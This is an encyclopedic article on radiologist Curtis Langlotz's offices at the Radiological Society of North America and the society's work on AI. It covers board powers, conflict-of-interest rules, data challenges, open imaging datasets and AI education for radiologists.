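# Curtis Langlotz's leadership on AI in the Radiological Society of North America

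## Langlotz's offices at the RSNA and the powers they carried

Curtis Langlotz is a Stanford University radiologist and artificial intelligence (AI) researcher. He sat on the board of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) from November 2016 to December 2024, serving as chair and then president in the last two years. During that time, deep learning, the technique behind most current image-recognition software, moved from research papers into products that radiologists could buy. The RSNA ran contests, courses and exhibitions on the subject, and Langlotz often spoke for them. How much of this was his own work depends on which office he held at the time and what that office let him decide.

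The RSNA is a membership society based in Oak Brook, Illinois. Its influence comes from teaching, publishing, awarding research grants and bringing people together. It does not license doctors or approve medical devices. RSNA (2016) put its membership at more than 54,000 radiologists, radiation oncologists, medical physicists and related scientists. The society publishes six journals, but its biggest undertaking is its annual meeting in Chicago. RSNA (2022) counted nearly 38,000 attendees at the 2022 meeting, which had more than 900 scientific papers and over 300 courses. More than 650 companies showed their products in the exhibit halls, according to RSNA Daily Bulletin's *Welcome to RSNA 2022* (2022).

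### Training and early standards

In *My Turn*, a column for RSNA members, Langlotz (2018) recalled entering Stanford's graduate programme in AI in 1981, before he turned to radiology. He earned a medical degree, a master's in AI and a doctorate in medical information science at Stanford, then trained as a radiologist at the University of Pennsylvania. He stayed on the faculty there for 20 years and returned to Stanford in 2014.

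Langlotz had spent more than 15 years on the RSNA's informatics projects by the time he joined the board. This work aimed to make hospital computers describe images in the same way. One hospital may file a scan as "CT head without contrast" and another as "noncontrast brain CT", and a program searching both archives will treat them as different exams. RadLex gives radiologists a common vocabulary for imaging. The LOINC-RadLex Playbook combines RadLex with LOINC, an international coding system for medical tests, to give each type of exam a standard code.

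These standards predate the deep learning boom, but their consistent terms make it easier to gather labelled training examples from several hospitals. Langlotz argued in 2018 that RadLex and structured reports would let radiologists produce training data during their ordinary image reading.

RSNA's press release introducing him as a new officer credits Langlotz with having "led the development" of both standards and of a library of report templates. Such releases tend to favor their subject, and many people contribute to a vocabulary of this kind, so he should be credited with no more than leading the work.

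### How a director reached the top

Until 2021 the RSNA's board had eight members. Under RSNA's *Bylaws* (2018), the membership elected one new director each year for a six-year term, and the longest-serving director became chairman. The other two seats went to the president and the president-elect, who also served as secretary-treasurer. In practice, chairmen went on to become president-elect and then president. James Borgstede, for example, was chairman in 2018, and RSNA (2019) announced him as president for 2020.

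Before becoming chair, each director served as board liaison for one area of the society's work and its committees. RSNA's *Board of Directors Cabinet Structure*, a chart from August 2016, shows five portfolios: science, publications and communications, education, international affairs, and information technology and annual meeting. When a liaison became chair, a new director was due to take over the portfolio. The chart lists Langlotz as chairman for 2022, with his portfolio going to the director joining that year. Because succession was by seniority, a director elected in 2016 would become chair six years later regardless of what members thought about AI by then.

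The forecast of a 2022 chairmanship was a year early. RSNA years run from one annual meeting to the next, so "2022" meant a term starting in late 2021. Langlotz became chair on 27 November 2022, and RSNA's *Building Intelligent Connections* (2024) dates his chairmanship to 2023. The position was not open earlier because in December 2021 the society reappointed Matthew Mauro, the director ahead of him, for a second year, according to Applied Radiology's *RSNA Names Bruce G. Haffty, MD, President and Appoints Others to Board*.

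Mauro said he would use the second term partly to "continue to implement our governance changes". The RSNA had put those changes to a members' vote that May (RSNA, 2021). The changes abolished the office of president-elect, set a seven-year term for standing directors (chair in the sixth year, president in the seventh) and allowed up to four extra directors on shorter terms. Mauro did not say that the new rules were the reason for his second term. The delay did not change when Langlotz became president, because under the old rules he would have been chairman in 2022, president-elect in 2023 and president in 2024.

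Langlotz also served as secretary-treasurer, a post that the RSNA's announcements of his later offices omit. The RSNA Daily Bulletin of 27 November 2022 lists him as both secretary-treasurer and liaison. Under the new rules, the board chooses one of its own members to hold the post for one year, so he probably started around the end of 2021. According to the RSNA's *Business meeting minutes*, Umar Mahmood, a nuclear medicine specialist at Massachusetts General Hospital, held the post by the following November.

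Mahmood succeeded Langlotz as president on 1 December 2024, as reported in Applied Radiology's *RSNA Names New President and Chair of the Board of Directors* (2024). RSNA's profile page *Curtis P. Langlotz, MD, PhD* still listed him as president in October 2025.

### What each office controlled

The starting dates in the table come from the society's announcements: one from 2016, RSNA (2022) for the chair and RSNA (2023) for the presidency. The powers come from the RSNA's 2016 chart and 2021 bylaws.

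| Dates | Office | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| 29 November 2016 to 27 November 2022 | Liaison for information technology and annual meeting | Responsibility for the Radiology Informatics Committee, corporate relations and technical exhibits |
| Probably late 2021 to November 2022 | Secretary-treasurer | Records, membership roster and supervision of the society's funds |
| 27 November 2022 to 26 November 2023 | Chair of the board | Agenda and conduct of board meetings; general supervision of the society's affairs |
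| 26 November 2023 to 1 December 2024 | President | Presiding at members' meetings; annual address; external relations |

The president has less control over the society than the title suggests. The president speaks for the society publicly, presides at members' meetings and may give an address at the annual meeting. The chair runs the board and supervises the society's affairs, but "subject to the control of the Board". The directors decide together how to spend the society's money. They also appoint committee members and journal editors, according to RSNA's *Board of Directors*, and employ the executive director, who manages the staff.

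The position of liaison was the least prestigious of these offices but probably the most useful for AI. It gave Langlotz six years of direct responsibility for the Radiology Informatics Committee, a group of volunteers who dealt with computing in radiology and whose subcommittees ran the early AI contests. He had served on the committee for years. But he was one of eight directors, and the committee's members did the work.

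He gave up that position when he became chair. The trade journalist Kania reported in *RSNA announces new chair of its board of directors* that Adam Flanders, another radiologist, would take over the informatics portfolio. So from late 2022, Flanders was the director closest to the RSNA's AI projects. Langlotz had broader but less direct authority as chair for a year, and after that he mainly had a platform for his views.

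### The programme of August 2018

In his August 2018 column, nearly two years into his time as liaison, Langlotz set out the RSNA's plans for AI and described the field's successive generations. As a student he had trained to build expert systems, programs made of true/false rules that could not handle the uncertainty in medical decisions. The next algorithms allowed for uncertainty, but engineers had to work out with a specialist which features separated a benign breast mass from a malignant one, and then write software to detect them. Deep learning removed much of that work because a network adjusts itself through repeated exposure to large sets of positive and negative examples. This often takes hours, whereas the older method took years.

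The success of these systems had led to claims that computers would replace radiologists. Langlotz called this "irresponsible hype", though he also expected AI to transform the specialty soon. He wrote that the RSNA would put its resources into education, research and innovation to bring about a fourth generation of AI, "working in harmony with radiologists".

Much of the programme was teaching. At the 2018 meeting, the society and the chip maker NVIDIA ran a classroom where anyone with a laptop could build and train an algorithm in 90 minutes. Webinars and short courses would follow outside the meeting. Researchers would get a new journal, *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, as well as grants and more labelled images. The images would be released through data challenges, which are public contests where teams build models on the same images. The showcase for companies in the exhibit hall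 would more than double in size that year, to over 70 vendors.

Langlotz was announcing the plans of the whole society, and he could only endorse those outside his own portfolio, not steer them. Under the division of work in the 2016 chart, he was responsible for the showcase, which came under technical exhibits, and the challenges, which came under the Radiology Informatics Committee. The courses belonged to the liaison for education, the journal to the liaison for publications and the grants to the liaison for science.

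The column was also a programme for getting AI built and understood, but it did not cover how a hospital should test a product before buying it or monitor it afterwards. Langlotz returned to the column in January 2024, by then as president, and shifted the emphasis to radiologists' daily work. In *My Turn*, he presented AI and other supportive tools as a way to make radiologists more efficient, reduce burnout and leave more time for communication. He made his fullest set of proposals at the end of his term, in the president's address covered by Radiology Business' *RSNA president offers 6 ingredients for a ‘better AI future’*.

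### Three grades of credit

Because the offices differed so much, credit for the RSNA's work on AI comes in three grades.

- Langlotz led or wrote some of it. RadLex, the Playbook, his columns and the 2024 address belong here. RSNA also credits him with leading the development of its imaging AI certificate, a course for radiologists.
- He oversaw other work as a board member. This covers what the committees in his portfolio did up to November 2022 and, much more thinly, what the society did while he was chair and president. Oversight means that he was answerable for the work and could have objected to it. It does not make him the designer of a contest or the author of its results.
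- Other people did the rest, in line with what he had proposed. Colleagues with different portfolios and the leaders who came after him fall under this heading. That their work matches his proposals is weak evidence that he caused it, since by 2018 a good many radiologists wanted the same things.

### Commercial interests and disclosure

As liaison, Langlotz was responsible for the committees that dealt with exhibitors. He had come to the board from the software business, and the RSNA's announcements of 2016, 2022 and 2023 all mention that he had founded three healthcare information technology companies. In 2016, the year he joined the board, Nuance Communications, a maker of dictation software for radiologists, bought the most recent of them, Montage Healthcare Solutions.

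The AI side of the exhibition grew during his time as liaison, from about 70 vendors expected in 2018 to more than 100 in 2022, by the RSNA Daily Bulletin's count. A director in that position could favour a company in which he had a stake or, even without a stake, come to see the industry's growth as a good in itself. Nothing in the public record shows that Langlotz did the first. On the second, he wrote warmly about the vendors in his 2018 column but also warned that enthusiasm for AI "can be excessive".

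The RSNA's conflict-of-interest policy, adopted in June 2006, requires every director to file a disclosure statement each year. Directors must report business ties worth more than $5,000 in one year or $10,000 over three, if the other party deals with the RSNA or could affect it. They must also report any shareholding above $25,000 in a company with a commercial interest that may be related to the society. The holdings of spouses and dependent children count towards these limits. The chair of the board decides whether a conflict exists. The board records a mild conflict in its minutes. If the conflict is more serious, the director leaves the room for the discussion and the vote. If that is not enough, the director must sell the interest or step down.

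Under the conflict-of-interest policy, Langlotz would have ruled on other directors' conflicts during his year as chair, and the president, Mauro, would have ruled on his. This process is largely out of public view because the policy does not require the society to publish the directors' statements. The RSNA was more open about the people who planned the scientific and teaching sessions, listing their company ties by name in its *2022 AMPPC Planners Disclosure* (2022). Its three announcements about Langlotz give the number of companies he founded and mention the sale of Montage, but they do not name the other two companies, or mention what he earned from the sale or whether he held shares or consulting posts while on the board.

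Speakers at the annual meeting, who were under separate disclosure rules, also often failed to report industry payments. Ethan Speir and colleagues looked at 198 presenters and moderators at the 2018 meeting who had taken such payments. Of these, 47% had failed to disclose at least one payment of more than $200, and the median undisclosed sum was $6,516 per physician. The researchers suggested that an "ambiguous" policy might be to blame, according to Health Imaging's *RSNA meeting’s ‘ambiguous’ disclosure policy pushing many radiologists to omit financial conflicts*. The findings show that the society could not rely on its members to report their own ties in full. The study has no information about Langlotz himself, and the 2016 chart put the scientific programme under a different liaison.

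By December 2024 the RSNA had split Langlotz's old portfolio between two directors. RSNA Daily Bulletin's *Greetings from the RSNA Board of Directors* (2024) lists Flanders as liaison for information technology and gives corporate relations to Richard Heller. The society gave no reason there for the split, but as a result the director responsible for AI projects no longer handles relations with the companies selling AI.

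Three months after Langlotz's presidency ended, Sirona Medical (2025), which sells software to radiology practices, announced that he would join its board of directors and introduced him as the RSNA's immediate past president. The company had raised $42 million late in 2024 to expand, according to AuntMinnie's *Langlotz joins Sirona Medical board of directors*. The appointment broke no rule in the 2006 policy, which requires former directors to keep the society's secrets but sets no waiting period before they work for an exhibitor or any other company.

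## Running data challenges and releasing open medical images

In August 2018, the month of his column on the RSNA's AI plans, Langlotz co-chaired a workshop on AI in medical imaging at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The other co-chair was Bibb Allen of the American College of Radiology, according to HospiMedica's *New Roadmap Outlines AI Research Priorities for Medical Imaging*. NIH, the college, the RSNA and the Academy for Radiology and Biomedical Imaging Research sponsored the event. Langlotz then became lead author, with 11 co-authors, of a research roadmap that the journal *Radiology* published in April 2019. RSNA's *Radiology Publishes Roadmap for AI in Medical Imaging* (2019) lists five priorities:

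- new ways to turn a scanner's raw signals into images that people can read
- automatic labelling of images, partly by extracting findings from radiologists' written reports
- learning methods designed for clinical images, including training spread across several hospitals
- AI that can explain its advice to the user
- proven methods for de-identifying and sharing images

Two of the five are about the supply of data, and the third would partly get around the shortage, because hospitals that train a shared model have less need to exchange scans. Researchers were held back by a lack of labeled images rather than by software, since laboratories were already building accurate systems quickly with free, open-source tools. A network learns from images labeled with the correct finding, but hospital archives usually record findings in written reports. Someone with specialist training has to label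 the images, and someone else has to remove the patients' identities before the scans can leave the hospital.

The RSNA had started on this problem before the roadmap came out, running its first data challenge in 2017. The roadmap then placed the work of the society's volunteers within a wider research agenda.

### How the RSNA makes a challenge

Kitamura, Prevedello, Colak and 14 other people involved in the work give the fullest account of the method in *Lessons Learned in Building Expertly Annotated Multi-Institution Datasets* (2024). They describe a 12-month schedule and are frank about what goes wrong. Langlotz was not a co-author.

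The organisers begin with a clinical question. They choose tasks that they are confident existing methods can handle, because a contest is useless if nobody can win it. A research project would instead look for a problem that AI might not be able to solve. The organisers also check that hospitals have enough cases, since a test with too few positive scans cannot separate good entries from lucky ones. The usual mistake is to attempt too much, because each extra disease or more detailed annotation adds work while the launch date stays fixed.

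Hospitals then collect the scans. Each hospital first needs ethics approval and a data agreement, which may take several months, and its staff then search old reports for suitable patients. Scans without the disease should come from the same sort of patients as scans with it, because otherwise a model can score well by recognising the type of patient rather than the disease. Hospitals also misread instructions. Kitamura and colleagues received chest scans for a contest on neck fractures, and scans taken with contrast dye when they had asked for scans without it.

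De-identifying a medical image takes more than deleting the patient's name, because the DICOM file format stores dozens of tags about the patient, the machine and the exam alongside the picture. The RSNA's volunteers build a new file containing only approved tags, list every distinct value that remains, and have a person read the list. Names may also appear in the picture itself, so reviewers look at the images too, though in a very large collection they may check only a sample. Even a leftover tag that identifies nobody can spoil the contest. If a timestamp or serial number happens to correlate with the diagnosis, models will learn to rely on it and then fail on new patients.

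The organisers have to balance the detail of annotations against the effort of making them. A yes-or-no label is quick, a box around the finding takes longer, and an exact outline takes longest. Volunteer radiologists first label 10 to 20 practice cases, and those who fall short retrain before they see the real data. Each then does about ten hours' work, often in return for group authorship of a paper. Some wrong labels in the training images are tolerable, but at least three people label each test case.

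Combining readers' answers can introduce a new error. In the 2018 pneumonia contest, the organisers kept only the area where the readers' boxes overlapped. This made the test boxes consistently smaller than the training boxes, which a single reader had drawn. To get the highest scores, entrants had to notice the difference and correct for it, though this skill would not help patients.

The organisers next divide the images into a training set, which everyone sees, and a test set with hidden answers. They make the two sets similar so that the ranking is fair. Kitamura and colleagues acknowledge that this means the contest does not select the model that would work best at an unfamiliar hospital.

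Organizers need to choose the score carefully because entrants will exploit it, and simple, familiar measures cause fewer surprises. In a neck-fracture contest, for example, a team unsure about a scan could hedge by reporting both a broken third vertebra and no fracture anywhere, which makes no medical sense.

Teams develop models on the labelled images and then run them on the unlabelled ones, according to RSNA's *AI Challenges*. In recent years, volunteers checked the prize-winning entries before the society announced the results. Afterwards, the RSNA releases the data and the winners release their code. The organisers need to attach a licence to the images, because without one nobody has permission to use them, even if they are easy to download.

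### The 2017 bone-age challenge

Entrants in the first contest had to estimate a child's bone age, a measure of how mature the skeleton is. Doctors use it to investigate growth disorders and to time hormone treatment. They usually estimate it by comparing an X-ray of the hand with an atlas of reference images, a method named after its creators, Greulich and Pyle.

*The RSNA Pediatric Bone Age Machine Learning Challenge* (2018), the organisers' paper, reports 12,611 training images, 1,425 validation images for checking progress, and 200 test images. According to *Deeplasia*, by Rassmann, Keller and colleagues (2023), the scans came from children's hospitals in Colorado and at Stanford, and all 200 test images came from Stanford. The reference age for each test image was a weighted average of six readings.

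The organisers ranked entries by mean absolute error, the average size of a model's mistakes regardless of direction:

MAE = (1/n) × Σ |estimated age − reference age|

Take three invented children, with ages in months:

| Child | Reference | Model's estimate | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 126 | 6 |
| B | 96 | 93 | 3 |
| C | 150 | 154 | 4 |

The errors add up to 13 months, and dividing by three gives 4.3. Without the absolute values, child B's underestimate would cancel part of the other errors and give a misleadingly low 2.3. The average doesn't show how the errors are distributed, so a model that was exactly right on two children and 13 months off on the third would also score 4.3.

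The best entry in the real contest did about as well as this invented model. *The automated Greulich and Pyle* (Chapke, Mondkar and colleagues, 2024) reports a best error of 4.27 months and a median of 5.99 across 48 submissions. The original paper's abstract gives 4.2 months for the winner and between 4.4 and 4.5 for the next four entries. It also reports 105 submissions from 48 users, so 48 is the number of entrants, not submissions. About 200 other individuals or teams registered but submitted nothing. RSNA's *AI Challenges Fuel Innovation Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) gives a figure of "700-plus entries", which matches neither count.

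Neighbouring reference images in the atlas can be a year apart, and readers often disagree about which one fits, which limits how low a model's error can go. Chapke and colleagues calculated that the error of a model scored this way could not be expected to fall much below 3.8 months for boys or 4.2 for girls. Averaging several of the contest's models cut the error from 4.55 to 3.79 months, according to RSNA's *Ensembling Improves Machine Learning Model Performance* (2019). The models had learned to reproduce the average opinion of a panel of doctors. This is useful because a clinic rarely has six readers, but it does not give a more accurate age than the panel's.

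The third-placed team, from Brazil, later externally validated its model on patients from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Serpa, Elias Neto and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a deep learning algorithm for bone age estimation*, ran the model on 714 X-rays from São Paulo. The model's error rose from 4.38 months in the contest to 7.68 months. The error was larger for the younger half of the children (8.43 months) than for the older half (6.41 months), and the model tended to overestimate young children's bone age.

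Some of that rise may come from the reference ages, which a single radiologist supplied in São Paulo. One reader's judgement is noisier than the average of six, so the study does not show how much worse the model itself performed. It found no significant difference between racial groups, but only 23 of the children were recorded as Black, too few to be reassuring. RSNA's 2026 article calls the results "favorable", a generous description given that the error grew by three-quarters.

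### Growth after 2017, and who did the work

The second contest was much larger. Volunteers, including specialists from the Society of Thoracic Radiology, marked signs of pneumonia on about 30,000 chest X-rays that NIH had already made public. Kaggle, a Google subsidiary that hosts data-science competitions, provided the platform and $30,000 in prizes. RSNA counted more than 1,400 teams in the training phase.

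Kaggle brought in programmers who had never worked on medical images, and later contests drew on hospitals around the world. The society went on to run contests on brain haemorrhage in 2019, blood clots in the lung in 2020, brain tumours and COVID-19 in 2021, neck fractures in 2022, and mammography and abdominal injuries in 2023. The figures below for the later contests come from Health Imaging's *RSNA announces winners of abdominal trauma AI challenge*, Imaging Technology News, AuntMinnie's *RSNA names winners of lumbar spine AI challenge* and RSNA.

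| Contest | Images | Entrants | Langlotz's office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age, 2017 | 14,236 X-rays, 2 hospitals | 48 users | Board liaison |
| Pneumonia, 2018 | About 30,000 X-rays | Over 1,400 teams | Board liaison |
| Abdominal trauma, 2023 | Over 4,000 CT scans, 23 sites | 1,125 teams | Chair |
| Lumbar spine, 2024 | MRI scans, 8 sites | 1,874 teams | President |
| Brain aneurysm, 2025 | CT and MRI scans, 18 sites | 1,147 teams | None |

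The 2026 contest is on knee MRI. Earlier entrants received clean labels, but this year's training data are more than 5,000 exams from 16 sites, with the radiologists' original reports in a dozen languages. Models have to learn from the reports what each scan shows, a task close to the roadmap's second priority. Two Cleveland Clinic doctors, Po-Hao Chen and Naveen Subhas, lead the contest, and the prizes total $77,000. RSNA (2026) set a closing date of 22 October and planned to announce the winners in November.

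Luciano Prevedello of Ohio State University and Safwan Halabi of Stanford did much of the early organising. Prevedello chaired the machine learning steering committee and Halabi chaired the subcommittee on data standards, both within the Radiology Informatics Committee. RSNA (2018) credits members of the two groups with overseeing the first contest. Langlotz was the board member responsible for the Radiology Informatics Committee during the first seven contests. He also promoted the contests, telling members that entrants had used the 2017 images to "exceed the performance of previously published AI systems".

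Langlotz co-wrote, with Halabi and others, a 2018 study of a Stanford bone-age model, which Chapke and colleagues cite. The model was trained and validated on 14,036 X-rays from two children's hospitals, the same number as in the first challenge's training and validation sets combined. The challenge thus seems to have grown out of research he took part in, although other people turned it into a contest.

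### The open collections

Researchers can use the images from a months-long contest for years after it ends. The RSNA has helped build three open image collections, and their terms of use differ in ways that matter to anyone hoping to make a product.

RICORD, the RSNA International COVID-19 Open Radiology Database, was an emergency project. Researchers had published dozens of models for reading COVID-19 scans, but most did badly on new data, partly because each had been trained on images from a single hospital. The RSNA appealed for images in April 2020 and received more than 200 responses from 20 countries. The first release came from only four sites, each in a different country, that already had curated data and agreements with the society. It held 240 chest CT scans and 1,000 chest X-rays, according to Tsai, Simpson and colleagues (2021), in *The RSNA International COVID-19 Open Radiology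 Database (RICORD)*.

Chest imaging specialists outlined the diseased areas on the CT scans of infected patients, and three radiologists classified each X-ray. The images are free for non-commercial research and teaching. Langlotz is not one of the paper's authors, but he spoke for the project as board liaison.

RICORD became part of a much larger collection, the Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC). The RSNA, the American College of Radiology and the American Association of Physicists in Medicine jointly lead MIDRC, and the University of Chicago hosts it. Langlotz is one of the principal investigators responsible for the project, so his role went beyond a director's oversight. Maryellen Giger of the University of Chicago was principal investigator of the main contract when MIDRC started, according to Imaging Technology News (2020).

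By June 2022 the RSNA had delivered over 30,000 exams to MIDRC, according to Imaging Technology News' *RSNA MIDRC Data Contribution Hits 30,000* (2022). The society also offered to pay hospitals to contribute, with preference for those treating diverse and vulnerable patients. Langlotz explained in Diagnostic Imaging's *Calling All Proposals RSNA Seeking COVID-19 Images for Database* that some hospitals "don't have access to the resources needed to contribute data". Without such payments, the images in a collection come mostly from patients at rich teaching hospitals.

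MIDRC now houses more than 500,000 imaging studies, according to RSNA's *Data for AI*. It had released more than 100,000 studies to the public by December 2022, according to RSNA's *MIDRC Publishes Over 100k Imaging Studies* (2022). Anyone who registers and accepts a data use agreement can use the public studies, according to MIDRC. MIDRC withholds other studies for independent tests of finished algorithms, including tests to support regulatory clearance.

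Most of MIDRC's money has come from the US government. NIH, which funds MIDRC through its biomedical imaging institute (NIBIB), awarded $9.84 million for the year from August 2021, according to a grant record in AI Analytics' *Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC) for Rapid Response*. ARPA-H, a federal agency for ambitious health research, awarded a further $12 million to extend the collection to cancer, according to UW Bioengineering's *Paul Kinahan and cross-organizational team awarded ARPA-H funding*. In May 2026 NIH asked organisations whether they could support MIDRC's operations. The notice, reproduced in G2Xchange's *NIBIB Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center* (2026), was market research and committed no money.

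The Medical Imaging Resource for AI (MIRA), the RSNA's own repository, holds images collected for the challenges. The society allows commercial use of the 2018 pneumonia images with attribution, but the mammography images come under a research use agreement, according to Andriole, Ball and colleagues in *RSNA Mammography Breast Cancer Detection (RSNA-SMBC) Dataset*.

The RSNA advertises its datasets as "triple-labeled by radiologists" and "fully anonymized", but both descriptions warrant some caution. Kitamura and colleagues require three readers only for test cases, and they warn against assuming that automated de-identification works perfectly.

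### Whether the challenges help patients

Some of the contests' most successful entrants are disappointed with what has come of them. Ian Pan, a radiologist in training in Boston, won the pneumonia contest and came second in the one on lung clots. He told RSNA that there are "so many barriers to implementation". He also thinks the tasks have been too narrow. A model that finds one urgent condition can move a scan up the queue, but the radiologist still has to read the whole scan. Pan would like contests that lead towards a general assistant. Felipe Kitamura, whose team came third in the bone-age contest and who now helps plan the contests, shares some of the disappointment.

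The results give reason for caution. After the 2023 mammography contest, researchers tested 1,537 entries on 10,830 single-breast exams. The median entry correctly cleared 98.7% of the exams without cancer but caught only 27.6% of the cancers, according to MedImaging's *RSNA AI Challenge Models Can Independently Interpret Mammograms*. The article calls this "excellent performance" despite the missed cancers. The median doesn't show how well the winners did, and no hospital would install a typical entry. But it does show that a contest can attract many entries without producing many usable tools.

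The organisers defend the contests by arguing that the winning model is not the main product. Errol Colak, a Toronto radiologist who helped run several of them, points to the open code and to the datasets, which are often among the first or largest of their kind. The bone-age images support his point. Rassmann and colleagues used them to train Deeplasia, a free program based on the winning entry's design, and tested it on German children with genetic bone disorders. Its average error was about 5.8 months, while two doctors reading the same X-rays differed by 9.5 months. Among normally developing children in Los Angeles, the program's error was again 5.8 months, but the doctors differed by only 4.4.

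Serpa and colleagues cite a randomised trial in several US hospitals (Eng and colleagues, 2021) that tested another model trained on the contest's images. According to the trial's title, the algorithm improved radiologists' assessment of skeletal age. This is the best evidence that a challenge has led to better care, though more accurate readings do not necessarily mean that children received better treatment.

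The disagreement is partly about what the contests are for. In its announcements, the RSNA says the contests exist to produce tools and improve patient care, whereas Kitamura and colleagues give education as the main goal and warn against assuming that outcomes will improve. The contests have worked well for teaching, recruiting programmers and sharing images, but the case that they improve care still rests largely on estimating bone age, an unusually tidy task whose answer is a single number.

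The RSNA has begun to respond to the complaint about narrow tasks. The knee contest covers several abnormalities at once. A planned contest on urgent abdominal scans will provide a benchmark that developers can keep using to test new models after the prizes are awarded.

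## Teaching radiologists to choose and use AI

Langlotz made his best-known case for teaching radiologists to use AI at the RSNA's annual meeting on 27 November 2017. He said that AI would not replace radiologists, "but radiologists who use AI will replace radiologists who don't", according to Health Imaging's *RSNA 2017* (2017). He was answering Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who had told a New Yorker writer in 2016 that it was obvious deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. Langlotz told Book (2024), a trade journalist, that he had tweeted the line in 2017 and that fears of replacement had proved unfounded.

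The sentence contains three claims: AI will not do a radiologist's whole job, a radiologist who uses it gains a real advantage, and employers will act on that advantage. Training could still be worth having for the patients' sake even if employers didn't care, but there would be little point in learning to use AI if it gave no advantage.

### Testing the 2017 line

In *Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Radiologists?*, Langlotz (2019) pointed out that researchers usually compare AI with radiologists on one disease or a handful, while a full catalogue of radiology diagnoses has nearly 20,000 terms. A tool can match a specialist on common chest conditions and still miss rare ones. Langlotz likened AI to an autopilot, which does the tedious flying but leaves a pilot to look out of the window when a sensor fails. He also cited US bank tellers, whose numbers rose from 485,000 in 1985 to 527,000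 in 2002 while the number of cash machines grew almost sixfold. This comparison is weaker than it looks because his last actual count dates from 2008, before phone banking was common, and his 2018 figure is a projection.

He also had a financial interest. The editorial discloses his consulting fees from one AI company, stock options from four, and research contracts with GE, Philips and Siemens.

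So far the profession has not shrunk. Smithsonian magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology* reports that the number of radiologists has grown steadily and is projected to rise by at least 26% over the next three decades. Siddiqui (2026), in *Addressing Radiology's Workforce Crisis*, describes a continuing shortage, though he comes from an AI company with a commercial interest in the issue. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, is less relevant than the headline implies, because the shortage of 600 people in the San Francisco Bay Area is of imaging technologists, who operate the scanners and do not interpret the images.

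These figures don't show whether AI could do the job. In the United States, a licensed physician must approve an AI tool's findings and is liable for them, as Christoph Wald of the American College of Radiology explained in Medical Brief's *AI changing radiology, but not replacing human input*. The European Union has cleared a tool that reads chest X-rays autonomously. Some of radiologists' job security therefore comes from laws that could change.

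Langlotz illustrated the advantage of using AI to Smithsonian magazine with a hypothetical case in which AI finds 95% of lung nodules and radiologists find 90%. Out of 1,000 nodules, the AI would miss 50. If the radiologist's errors were independent of the AI's, the radiologist would find 45 of those 50, and together they would miss five. The real gain will be smaller because faint nodules are hard for both to find and the radiologist must keep the AI's correct findings while rejecting its false ones.

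Breast screening provides the best evidence that radiologists working with AI do better. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reported a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI caught 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common, but that difference could be due to chance. Interim results had also shown a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload, according to ecancer's January 2026 report on the trial. That helps where radiologists are scarce, but it also means that AI took over work that radiologists used to do.

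In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Langlotz said that detection and triage tools can slow radiologists down, because someone has to work out which alerts are true. He expects more from software that drafts reports. The article reports that one such product, from Rad AI, saves about an hour per nine-hour shift, but Rad AI's co-founder is one of the article's sources, so this is best treated as a vendor's claim.

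Langlotz's 2019 editorial contains a counterexample to his own line. US radiologists rushed to buy computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms after legislation gave them extra payment for using it, but later research found that it had no appreciable effect on their accuracy. The line holds only for radiologists who pick the right tool, which is a better argument for teaching them about AI than the threat of replacement.

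The claim about employers has the least evidence to support it. Linda Moy, a breast radiologist who helped direct the RSNA's AI certificate, said in RSNA (2021) that it had "significant value" for hiring, promotion and job security, but gave no figures. Smithsonian magazine's numbers cover the whole profession, so they cannot show whether AI users get better jobs. A shortage also makes the prediction less likely, since a department with empty posts can hardly turn away a good radiologist for not knowing AI. Employers do not seem to be insisting on AI training either. In a 2026 American Medical Association survey cited by Smithsonian magazine, more than a quarter of physicians said they had received none, and only 11% had received a lot.

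The prediction may apply better to practices than to individual radiologists. About two-thirds of US radiology departments use AI in some way, according to an unpublished survey described by Medical Brief, and one purchase can change the work of everybody in a department. WKNO's *How AI is reshaping radiology* (2026) describes new "AI-native" practices that claim to make their radiologists more efficient. If those claims are true, slower practices will lose contracts regardless of what their radiologists know about AI.

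### Webinars, a classroom and a course for residents

The RSNA taught AI in a series of 60-minute webinars. The first, on 29 August 2018, introduced AI and machine learning, and the society scheduled three more through February 2019, according to Imaging Technology News' *RSNA Launches Artificial Intelligence Initiatives for 2018 and Beyond* (2018). A two-day course in Paris in September 2018 covered how to fit AI into existing imaging work.

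The Deep Learning Classroom at the annual meeting let attendees use the software themselves in 90-minute sessions run by NVIDIA's instructors. The 2017 class gave a general overview, and more than 1,000 people attended. The 2018 class dealt more with medical images, including segmentation (outlining an organ or a tumour) and data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images to give the network more varied examples). Ninety minutes is enough to see how a network learns from examples, but building a model is a different skill from judging somebody else's. NVIDIA also had a commercial interest in more people building models, because it sells the chips used to train them.

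The RSNA and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, of which Langlotz is a former president, run a week-long online course in imaging informatics for radiology residents. Nabile Safdar, Tessa Cook and Katherine Andriole developed it, mainly for residents in their fourth year. Imaging Technology News (2022) describes live lectures, small-group discussions, homework, and assessments before and after. AI is one of several subjects, which also include how hospitals get paid and how to deal with vendors. Both matter when a department buys software. The assessments could show what residents learn, but PubMed, the main index of medical papers, does not appear to contain an evaluation of the course.

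The journal *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* is for people who want the evidence itself. It began publishing online every two months in early 2019 and ran an editorial by Langlotz that May. Its founding editor, Charles Kahn, still held the post in September 2026, when AuntMinnieEurope's *Charles Kahn on AI Advances in Radiology Publishing* (2026) reported that research in the field had become more rigorous and easier to reproduce. Kahn also picks material for the RSNA's online teaching, and the journal's newsletter carries essays for people who would not read a technical paper.

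### The AI certificate

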